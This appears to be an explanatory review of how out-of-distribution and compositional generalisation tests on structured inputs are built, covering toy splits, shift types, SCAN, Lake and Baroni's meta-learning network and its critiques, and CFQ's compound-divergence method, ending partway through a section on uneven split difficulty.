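# Out-of-distribution generalisation tests on structured inputs: how they are built, what they reveal and how far their results carry

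## What it means to test a model outside its training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to answer correctly on inputs that come from a different process than the examples it learned from. Machine-learning researchers usually build a model by giving a program many examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match. They then test the model on examples they held back. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of language-processing research, recounts that for decades the held-back examples only had to be different from the training examples. Researchers split the data at random. By 2019, scores on such tests had reached human level on a wide range of language tasks. Meanwhile, a growing number of studies found that high-scoring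 models failed on longer sentences, new combinations of familiar words, or text from another source.

Here, a distribution is a process that produces examples, some more often than others. Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training examples, as when a model learns from film reviews on one website and is tested on others from the same site. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a process that differs in a stated way, such as one that produces reviews of kitchen appliances. The difference needs to be stated because a low score is hard to interpret without knowing what changed.

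Many of the sharpest tests use structured inputs, which are made of parts in definite relations to each other. Examples include a command, a formula, a molecule, a row of a table and even a short phrase like "red square", where "red" gives the colour of the thing that "square" names.

### Ten phrases, split two ways

Suppose the task is to translate a phrase into a two-digit code. The colour gives the first digit (red is 1, blue is 2) and the shape gives the second (circle is 5, square is 8), so "red square" becomes 18. A short program can produce any number of phrases with their codes. Researchers call such a program, or the grammar inside it, a generator. Here the generator has produced ten items, some of them repeated, as in real data.

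| Phrase | Code | Copies in the set | Copies in training, one random split | Copies in training, "red square" split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| red circle | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| blue square | 28 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| blue circle | 25 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A split is a rule that divides a dataset into training and test examples. Both splits in the table put seven items in the training set and three in the test set. The random split shuffles the items before dividing them. The other puts every "red square" item in the test set, while "red" and "square" each still appear in training as part of other phrases. Exact-match scoring counts an output as correct only if every symbol is correct, so 17 for "red square" is marked wrong even though its first digit is right.

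Suppose one system stores each training phrase with its code and has no output for anything else, while a second works out a digit for each word and joins the digits. Both score three out of three on the random split in the table. The first system gets a perfect score on 85% of random splits, because 102 of the 120 ways to pick three test items from these ten leave at least one copy of every phrase in training. On the "red square" split, it scores zero and the second system scores 100%.

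The random split is still needed because a system that learned nothing would also score zero on "red square". Only the random split distinguishes that system from one that handles familiar phrases but fails on the new combination. The "red square" split is narrow. Its three test items are the same phrase, so a system that always gives the same output for the same input can score only 0 or 100%. The result also doesn't show how the system would handle a longer phrase such as "red square blue circle", or whether holding out "blue circle" would have produced the same score. Novelty in this split is all-or-nothing, whereas later benchmarks use compound divergence, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the combinations in the test differ from those in training.

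### The argument behind the question

The contrast between stored phrases and reusable words goes back to a debate in cognitive science. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units, the ancestors of today's neural networks. Their evidence was that linguistic abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had only memorised phrases from a book might be able to say just one of these. Systematicity follows if sentences and thoughts are built from reusable parts, but is unexplained if each is an unanalysed whole. A network can have one ability without the other, so connectionism didn't explain why minds always have both. Fodor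 and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might well implement a symbolic system.

A benchmark score measures only part of this. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences. A list of the four would produce flawless behaviour but would not explain why every speaker has exactly those four. The ten-item set has the same weakness, since a stored table of its four phrases would never make an error. Deleting an entry and checking whether it can be recovered from the rest makes part of the philosophical question measurable.

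How much such a test measures depends on which items the researchers hold out. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a network that Lake and Baroni had trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages and had presented as an answer to the 1988 challenge. They kept the original set-up and generated 100 new query strings at random. The network solved 51 of them however the words and colours were matched, 24 only some of the time, and 25 never. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, so we don't know how humans would compare, but the result is a reason not to conclude much from a handful of held-out items.

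### The same split at full size

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN, which extends SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with sequences of actions. Each gSCAN input is a command together with a small grid of coloured objects, and the model must output the actions that carry out the command. One split is similar to the toy split but larger. No training command in it has a red square as its target, although red squares appear as background objects, yellow squares are the target 16,725 times, and many other commands contain the word "red". The baseline network got an average of 23.51% of the test commands exactly right over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.82 percentage points.

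The spread across repeated runs deserves as much attention as the average. These runs commonly differ in their seed, the random starting point of training. Two models trained on the same ten phrases with different seeds may give different codes for "red square". When the spread is nearly as large as the mean, the training data have evidently not determined what the network does when the target is a red square, so its behaviour depends on chance differences in training. This condition is called underspecification.

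A year later, in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that a general-purpose Transformer (the network design behind current language models) with a mechanism for relating words to parts of the scene did well on most of gSCAN's splits. It also beat earlier designs made specially for the benchmark. The baseline's poor performance therefore reflected one network and one training set, and was a weak basis for conclusions about neural networks in general.

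gSCAN also illustrates a point that Mannekote (2024), in *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, makes about the whole area: the difficulty lies in what exactly "unseen" means. In a companion split yellow squares are frequent targets in training, but the commands only ever call them "the square", "the big square" or "the small square". The object is familiar there and its description is new. With red squares the object is familiar as scenery, and new as something to walk to.

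### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

Write *x* for an input and *y* for its answer. The probability of meeting a given pair is then

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how often the input turns up and p(y | x) is the rule from input to answer. Hupkes and colleagues sort shifts by which factor moves. In a covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The "red square" split is an extreme case, since the phrase goes from never in training to always in the test while its code remains 18.

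In a concept shift (Hupkes and colleagues prefer "label shift"), the rule itself changes. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In the toy set, a concept shift would mean that the correct test answer has its digits reversed, 81 for "red square", with nothing in the input to signal the change. Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what a good model should answer. A common fix is to add the missing information to the input. If the phrase reads "reversed: red square", and training included other phrases with that marker, the rule is constant again and only the inputs are new. The inputs and the rule can also change together. Most OOD research and most tests on structured inputs deal with covariate shift.

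### Why generated data suit these tests

When a test uses natural text, somebody has to supply the right answer for every example, and switching from one source to another changes many things at once. Appliance reviews differ from film reviews in vocabulary, length, authorship and what counts as praise. A program that generates the inputs avoids both problems. It computes the answers to inputs nobody has written before, and it lets the researcher withhold one kind of example from training while leaving the rest unchanged. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) lists gSCAN's splits by what they withhold: one withholds every example whose target is a red square, another every example whose target is south-west of the starting position, and another every example that combines the verb "pull" with "while spinning".

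Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) took this control further in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. To test only how models handle words such as "every", "no" and "not", they replaced ordinary vocabulary with invented tokens and made any two nouns or verbs being compared either identical or unrelated. They used an automatic theorem prover to work out every label. A model's failure on such data can't be explained by a gap in its vocabulary.

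Hupkes and colleagues rank sources of shift by how much the experimenter controls, from naturally occurring shifts to fully generated data. Fully generated data gives the most control, but it is also the least like the text and records that people want models to handle.

### What makes such a test fair

A failure on "red square" counts against a model only if the training data give grounds for the intended answer. Every word must appear in training, since otherwise nothing would link "red" to the digit 1, but that is not enough. If the training set were cut to "red circle" with code 15 and "blue square" with code 28, it would still contain all four words, but two rules would fit it equally well. A rule that puts the colour first gives "red square" the code 18, while one that puts the shape first (circle 1, square 2, red 5, blue 8) gives it 25. Marking 25 wrong would penalise the model for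 lacking information it never received. Adding "blue circle" with code 25 to the training set would rule out the shape-first rule, which gives that phrase the code 18.

Geiger and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition. They break a problem into a tree of small operations and consider a simple learner that is given the tree and memorises the correct value at every step. Training data are fair if this learner can master the whole task from them, which it can if the data show every operation with every possible input. Their small example has eight sentences of the form "A implies B", where A is true or false and B is a truth value preceded by either "not" or an operator that does nothing. Four well-chosen sentences are enough for training. Because "implies" acts on truth values, "not false" gives it the same input as plain "true", so four sentences can cover all four pairs of inputs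 to "implies" and both inputs to each of the other operators. The other four sentences are new, but every step in them has appeared in training.

By this strict standard, the "red square" split is arguably unfair. If joining two digits counts as an operation, the training data never joins 1 to 8, and the memorising learner has no entry for it. The split is fair only if we also assume that joining works the same way for all digits. Most people would readily accept that assumption, and tests of new combinations nearly always rely on a similar one. However, such assumptions do not always hold in natural language, where "red herring", for example, seldom refers to a fish.

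Evidence is mixed on whether failures come from the data or the model. Geiger and colleagues found that the ordinary networks of 2019 fell short even on data that met their strict standard, so missing information cannot explain those failures. Only models designed around the task reached high accuracy, and even those made errors. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), however, reports that simple changes to the training examples in a SCAN task brought ordinary networks close to perfect on new combinations. Training data can contain enough information in principle and still be too sparse for a particular network to learn from, in which case the score reflects both the data and the network.

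A fair test also requires that researchers not use it to choose the model. Every model has settings that researchers choose by trial, such as its size or the length of training. If they train twenty versions and keep whichever does best on "red square", they have used the test to select the model, and the score no longer measures performance on something new. The gSCAN baseline's scores varied so much between runs that reporting only the best run would have made the result look much better. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing settings on a separate validation set, drawn from either the training distribution or another held-out combination, and by running the real test rarely.

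### Models that have read much of the internet

All of this assumes that somebody can list what was in the training data, which is easy for the ten phrases. But a large language model is pretrained on text from much of the web before anyone gives it a particular task, and the phrase "red square" is common in that text. Researchers can delete the phrase from the examples they supply themselves but not from the pretraining data, and often they cannot check what that data contains, because many developers do not publish it. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that take the test to be new without checking.

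Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, argued that uncontrolled exposure to words during pretraining inflates scores. Some benchmarks restrict certain words to a few contexts in training and then test them in others, but this restriction is ineffective if the model already saw the words in those other contexts during pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing the restricted words with ones absent from pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not. Earlier exposure could therefore explain why a pretrained model passes such a test, but it could hardly explain a failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark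 resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

Models that handle both images and text have a similar problem. The older method was to test them on a category of object left out of their training data, but *OODBench* (2026) calls this "empirically unverifiable" for models trained on open-world data.

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the idea of a single training distribution. A current model is typically pretrained, then trained on sample instructions with responses, then on human preferences, and each stage has its own data. The paper defines an input as OOD relative to a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format, for example, may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely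 under the instruction data. A failure on it would then be a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. This definition makes claims more precise but no easier to check, because people outside the developer cannot estimate what is unlikely under data they have never seen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and grade each stage's data as fully observable, partially observable or unobservable.

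Some researchers use a model small enough to control. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters trained a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, then put one typing error into a chosen share of the words in the test stories. They expected the machine-written stories to contain no typing errors, and the model read letter by letter, so a misspelling could not change how the text was split into tokens. They could therefore specify the shift and increase it gradually, though in a model far smaller than the ones whose behaviour is in dispute.

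## SCAN: turning commands into actions

SCAN is a set of 20,910 short English commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether neural networks still had the weakness that Fodor and Pylyshyn described in 1988.

### How a command turns into actions

SCAN has a tiny vocabulary, in which "walk", "run", "look" and "jump" each stand for one action, and "turn left" and "turn right" stand for two more. Adding a direction to a verb puts a turn before the action, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Adding "opposite" puts two turns before the action. "Around" repeats the turn and the action four times, so the agent ends up facing the way it started. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins two phrases in the order given, while "after" reverses their order.

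To decode "jump around left after jump twice", start with the joining word. "After" puts the second half first, so the sequence opens with "jump twice", or JUMP JUMP. In the other half, "jump left" is LTURN JUMP, and "around" calls for four of those. The answer has ten actions:

JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP

A system that treated "after" like "and" would produce the same ten actions but put the two opening jumps at the end, and exact-match scoring would mark the whole output wrong.

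The grammar has no recursion, meaning that no phrase can contain another of its own kind, so the number of commands is finite and easy to check. Four verbs can each form a phrase alone. These four and "turn" also combine with two directions in three ways (plain, "opposite" and "around"), which makes 30 more phrases. Each of these 34 can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. Joining any two of the 102 with "and" or "after" gives 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 commands, and the 102 single phrases bring the total to 20,910.

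### Random commands and longer ones

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, the standard design for machine translation at the time. One half of the network takes in the command word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers. The other half uses that list to produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations in every experiment, with five random seeds for each.

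On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. The configuration that did best overall scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands and about 54% after training on 2%, but only 5% after training on 1%, or some 210 commands. These scores are impressive, but the network mostly had to combine phrases it had already seen. Even the 2% training set contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", eight times on average.

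In their second experiment, Lake and Baroni trained networks on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best score on this test was 20.8%, and the configuration that did best overall scored 13.8%. That configuration succeeded almost only at the shortest test lengths, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

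One possible explanation is that the network could produce the right actions but ended its output too early. Lake and Baroni tested this by supplying the correct output length and using the network's second-ranked action whenever it would otherwise have stopped short. The top score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explains a good part of that network's errors. It doesn't explain all of them, since accuracy still fell from about 96% on commands needing 24 actions to about 23% on those needing 48. The best overall configuration gained much less, from 13.8% to 23.6%.

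The length split also keeps the combination of "around" with "thrice" out of training. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that phrases such as "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions by themselves, so training contains none of them, yet about 80% of the test commands include one. In the count above, eight of the 102 phrases have this form, and 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands (80.2%) contain at least one. A wrong answer may therefore reflect either the length of the output or the missing combination, and the overall score doesn't show which.

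### "Jump" and "turn left"

The third experiment is closest to the philosophical argument. Training included "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command that did not involve jumping. The test used all the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up roughly 10% of what the network trained on, so lack of practice with the word was not the problem. The best network scored 1.2%. When they ran the same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best network scored 90.3%.

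The two cases have similar inputs but differ in their outputs. LTURN is part of the correct answer to "walk left", "run around left" and thousands of other commands, so the network had plenty of training in producing it before, after and between other actions. JUMP occurred in training only as the complete answer to a one-word command, so the network never saw it next to another action. The network's internal representations fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni measured how similarly the network represented different commands, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so what the network had learned about "run" did not carry over to "jump".

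Lake and Baroni concede that a network in the "jump" test might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 4.1% with four added commands, 15.3% with eight, 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed dozens of examples, when one would be enough if verbs are interchangeable.

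The network's errors on the "turn left" test were also odd, despite its high score. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands in which one half was exactly "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second, which is a reason to doubt that the network reached 90% accuracy by learning something like the rule.

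*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) places the splits on an older scale by Hadley. On that scale, the random split tests weak systematicity, where words keep the positions they had in training, and the "jump" split tests strong systematicity, where the model must handle a word in positions where it never occurred in training.

### Attempts to solve it

Specialised networks soon did well on SCAN. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes designs that process word order and word meaning along separate pathways and score almost perfectly. According to the paper, these designs are drastic changes that nobody has shown to work at scale outside these benchmarks.

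Other researchers changed the training data rather than the network. One method, GECA, makes extra training examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), it reaches 82% on "jump" and on a split that withholds "around right", but stays below 52% on later SCAN splits designed to maximise compound divergence. The extra examples show that "jump" can appear where "walk" does, which is evidence the original split had removed.

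Pretraining has a similar effect, though the reason is less clear. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, trained Google's T5 language model on SCAN with and without its earlier training on web text. For the version with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), pretraining raised the "jump" score from 0% to 96.1%, but the length score only from 0.6% to 8.3%. The "jump" gain may have come from English text that already contained the word. Orhan doubts that this is the main reason, because a German-to-French translation model with no English in its training also improved, from 2.9% to 62.7%. Yet among the mid-sized models, English pretraining gave 93.6% on "jump", compared with 9.7% for pretraining on 101 languages and 5.2% for pretraining mostly on program code. Familiarity with English probably does matter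 for this split, even if it doesn't fully explain the gain.

The most striking result on length came from prompting, which means putting instructions or examples in a language model's input without changing its parameters. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a command into smaller ones and then solve these in order, with each answer added to the input for the next. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". With this method, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 99.7% of the length split, compared with 16.2% when it was asked to reason step by step without the decomposition.

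The 99.7% measures how well the model applied rules that people had laid out for it, whereas Lake and Baroni's 2017 networks had to find the rules in data. Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of how to break up a command and 14 of how to translate one, choosing the 14 to cover the meaning of every construction in SCAN. The model also wrote its answers in a shorthand, with "LOOK" * 2 for two looks, and a separate program expanded them, so the model never had to write out 48 actions. (In a separate check, the model could do the expansion itself after a few examples, also with 99.7% accuracy.) It made 13 errors, all of familiar kinds. In seven it treated "after" as "and", and in six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to an "around" phrase, for instance producing nine repetitions instead of four times three.

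Ordinary training on SCAN still does not solve the length split, at least for models of moderate size. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (May 2026), Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers to a command and training favours the better ones. Reinforcement learning raised scores a little on the "turn left" split and more on the length split, where Llama's score nearly doubled, but neither model scored above 23.4% on length.

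| System | Tested by | "Jump" | "Turn left" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, best on each split | Lake and Baroni | 1.2% | 90.3% | 20.8% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, no pretraining | Orhan | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, pretrained | Orhan | 96.1% | 94.5% | 8.3% |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting | Zhou and colleagues | at least 99% | at least 99% | 99.7% |
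| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Fu and Liu | not reported | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning (composite reward) | Fu and Liu | not reported | 70.7% | 23.4% |

The rows differ in training method as well as in model, so small gaps between them mean little. Surprisingly, though, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters does worse on "turn left" than a small recurrent network from 2017. Specialised systems still score much higher. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on the full task for MIRAGE, which was trained on randomly generated grammars and uses a library of schemas for SCAN's constructions. Adding the same library to the input of an ordinary Transformer lowered some of its scores and helped only slightly with length. These results don't show how the largest current models would do, and SCAN has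 been public long enough that their pretraining data may contain it.

### Training a network on many small languages

In their first paper, Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn to look for general rules if it had to handle many different tasks with similar underlying rules. They followed this up in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), published in *Nature*, and claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In their method, which they call meta-learning for compositionality, the network trains on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. Each episode's input contains study examples, which pair made-up words with coloured circles, followed by a query to translate. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it has to work out each new language from the examples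 in the input.

In the test language, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, as "after" does in SCAN, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Like "jump", one colour word appears only by itself in the study examples, but the queries use it in combinations.

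Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online. After 14 study examples, the participants answered 80.7% of queries correctly, and 72.5% of those that needed a longer output than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8%. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer to each query instead of sampling, the most systematic of ten training runs made no errors. The average run scored 92.9%. Lake and Baroni report in the supplement that GPT-4, the strongest language model available to them at the time, scored 58% when the study examples and queries were in order of length and 14% when both were in random order.

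The close match between 82.4% and 80.7% is largely a result of how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human mistakes as well as successes, so they replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human errors, at about the rate people made them. The network's mix of errors was still somewhat different from people's. Treating every word as the name of a single colour made up 56.3% of the network's errors but 24.4% of people's.

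They also tried the method on SCAN. During training they kept reshuffling which word had which meaning, so that a verb could stand for one action in one episode and another in the next. An ordinary Transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, while the same design trained this way got 0.22% wrong. With the reshuffling, a network can do well only by treating verbs as interchangeable, which the original training set left networks to infer. On the length split, where swapping verbs doesn't help, the method got every command wrong.

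### The 2025 and 2026 critiques

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) checks how new the test languages were by comparing the 200 that Lake and Baroni held out for validation with the 100,000 used in training. Of the 200, 179 have a set of function rules that had already occurred together in training, if one ignores which word carries which meaning. The network still failed on some of them. In the worst case, it got 41% of the answers right and kept confusing a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

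Goodale and Mascarenhas, whose random queries came up earlier, published a more detailed critique in June 2026. In one experiment, they changed one word in a query that the network could already solve. Suppose blue is the colour whose word appears only by itself in the study examples. With English words in place of the invented ones, the solved query then has the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice". They replaced the first "blue" with "red", a colour that the study examples do show in combinations. The correct answer to the new query is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 1,993 of 4,320 different assignments of words and colours, or 46%. Accepting another possible grouping of the words would raise this to 70%. Success also depended on which colour played the part of blue, ranging from 62% for green to 16% for yellow, even though the colours are arbitrary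 symbols in this task.

In another experiment they kept the language and changed only the number of repetitions that "thrice" stood for. Function rules in Lake and Baroni's training had always produced between two and eight symbols. The network could not learn a rule that repeats its input nine times, or one that outputs it just once. From two to eight repetitions, accuracy fell as the number rose. Outside that range, the network failed even when the study examples included the query and its answer, so that it only had to copy.

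This seems to conflict with the 2023 supplement, where Lake and Baroni tested 26 function rules absent from training and got over 99% right. But all of those rules produced exactly eight symbols when applied to single colour words, so they were new arrangements of a familiar length. The queries also differed, because Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original test queries, some of which combine several functions. With eight repetitions, one such query needs 11 symbols, more than any output in training, so part of the decline they found between two and eight repetitions may be the length problem already seen in SCAN. Length can't explain the failure on a single repetition, though.

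Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks with different mixtures of rules. When rules of every length from two to eight were equally common, the network struggled to generalise at all. When they left out rules of length four, the network could not reliably learn them at test time, although it had trained on shorter and longer ones.

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. Lake did privately suggest that the critics shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order was the problem. Shuffling raised the score on the "red surround blue" query from 46% to 64%. Goodale and Mascarenhas count this as a further sign of fragility, since the order of the examples doesn't affect the correct answer. Lake and Baroni had also conceded in their 2023 article that meta-learning would not let a standard network handle episodes unlike those it trained on. Nine repetitions clearly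 fall under that concession. Whether four should, when training covered three and five, depends on how far one expects a systematic learner to fill gaps in its training.

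## CFQ: measuring how far the test is from the training data

Each SCAN split withholds one thing that a researcher picked by hand, and the gap between the "jump" and "turn left" scores showed how much that choice matters. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure, before training any model, how far a test set is from its training set.

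The CFQ method treats every example as a set of basic building rules, called atoms, joined into combinations called compounds. In a good test, the atoms are about as common in the test set as in training, while the compounds are as different as possible. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?", because it combines familiar parts in a new way.

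### Generating the questions

The method requires a record of which rules went into each example. Existing question datasets didn't have one, so Keysers and colleagues generated their own dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It pairs 239,357 English questions with queries to Freebase, a large public database of facts. The queries are in SPARQL, a standard language for searching such databases, and the model has to turn each question into its query.

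The generator has 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. Its 211 grammar rules build a question together with a formal statement of its meaning. Another 17 rules rewrite that statement, and 21 turn it into SPARQL. The remaining 194 supply background knowledge, such as which Freebase property corresponds to directing a film. The resulting question has gaps where names belong, so the generator runs the query on Freebase and fills the gaps with names that give an answer. If no names do, it drops the question. Before training, Keysers and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as M0, so that no model would fail because of an unfamiliar film title.

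Most of the questions are grammatical and clear, though long-winded. A few are strange because of how Freebase represents things. For example, one question is whether somebody was "a Dutch film producer's country of nationality's employee", because Freebase uses the same entry for a country and its government.

While building a question, the program records every rule it applies and which other rules that step depends on, which forms a graph. An atom is a single rule in this graph, and a compound is a connected piece of it. Because a long question contains many overlapping compounds, a simple count would include the same novelty several times. Keysers and colleagues therefore weight each compound by how independently it occurs. If 60% of a compound's occurrences are inside one larger compound, and no other larger compound contains it more often, its weight is 0.4. If it only occurs inside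 that larger compound, its weight is 0.

### The divergence formula

Let pₖ be the share of compound k among all compounds in the training set, and qₖ its share in the test set. The similarity of the two sets is

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where P stands for the training shares, Q for the test shares, and the sum runs over all compounds. C is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have no compound in common. The divergence is 1 − C. Atom divergence uses the same formula with the shares of atoms. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

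Suppose there are only two compounds, A and B. The training set is 90% A and 10% B, and the test set is 10% A and 90% B. With α at 0.5, C is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so the divergence is 0.40. With α at 0.1, C is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or about 0.85, so the divergence is 0.15. In the table, the test set stays the same and B becomes rarer in training.

| Training set | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
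|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 99% A, 1% B | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 100% A, no B | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With α at 0.1, the divergence stays fairly low as long as B occurs in training at all, but jumps from 0.30 to 0.87 when B's share falls from 1% to zero. This happens because raising a small share to the power 0.1 brings it much closer to 1 (0.01 becomes 0.63), whereas zero remains zero. With α at 0.5, the same step adds only 0.09. The low exponent therefore suits compounds, where it matters most whether a combination appears in training at all, and the higher one suits atoms, each of which should be equally frequent in both sets.

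The "red square" split from the ten-phrase example shows why the atoms need checking too. If the phrases are the compounds and the words are the atoms, the compound divergence is 1, the highest possible value. But "red" and "square" each make up a seventh of the words in training and half of the words in the test, which gives an atom divergence of 0.47. A model that failed might be struggling with rare words as well as with a new combination. Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02 in their splits, while Lake and Baroni's "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08.

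### Building the hardest splits

An exhaustive search for the split with the highest compound divergence would take far too long, so Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn. Each time, it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It may also remove an example at some steps, which helps it recover from poor early choices. Because some choices are random, repeated runs give different splits.

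Splits built to make compound divergence as high as possible are called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. Three MCD splits of CFQ have divergences between 0.69 and 0.71, each with about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. Three MCD splits of SCAN have divergences of about 0.74. Splitting by output length gives 0.18 on CFQ and 0.44 on SCAN. The difference between training and test questions is hard to see by eye. Keysers and colleagues printed 20 random questions from each side of one CFQ split, and both lists contain the same kinds of question about directors, spouses and sequels.

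### What the first models got wrong

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks: an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention, which lets it look back at individual input words; a Transformer; and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They chose the networks' settings on a random split so that no information about the withheld compounds could leak into training.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
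|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

More training data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. On random splits, a tenth of the data was enough for more than 95% accuracy, and on the high-divergence splits accuracy had largely stopped improving by about 80,000 questions.

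They also built a series of splits with compound divergences from zero to the maximum, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (measured by R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. The comparison somewhat favours divergence, because the series was designed to cover its full range while length varied only incidentally. Length still matters, since the models did worse on the split by output length than its modest compound divergence would predict.

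The networks' most common error was leaving out a clause of the query. On the first MCD split, this happened in 43% to 49% of test examples, depending on the network. One question that every network failed in every run was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The correct query has five conditions: the person is male, directed M0, directed M1, edited M0 and edited M1. The wrong query that Keysers and colleagues print leaves out the last condition. The training data included 1,432 questions with two verbs and one object and 909 with one verb and two objects, but none with two verbs and two objects.

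Exact-match scoring counts a query as wrong if its conditions are in a different order, even though it returns the same answer. Such cases made up less than 2% of the test set, so they don't explain the low scores.

### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

The Universal Transformer's scores vary widely around their average of 18.9%. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) points out that the model scored 37.4% on the first MCD split, 8.1% on the second and 11.3% on the third, although all three splits have nearly the same divergence.

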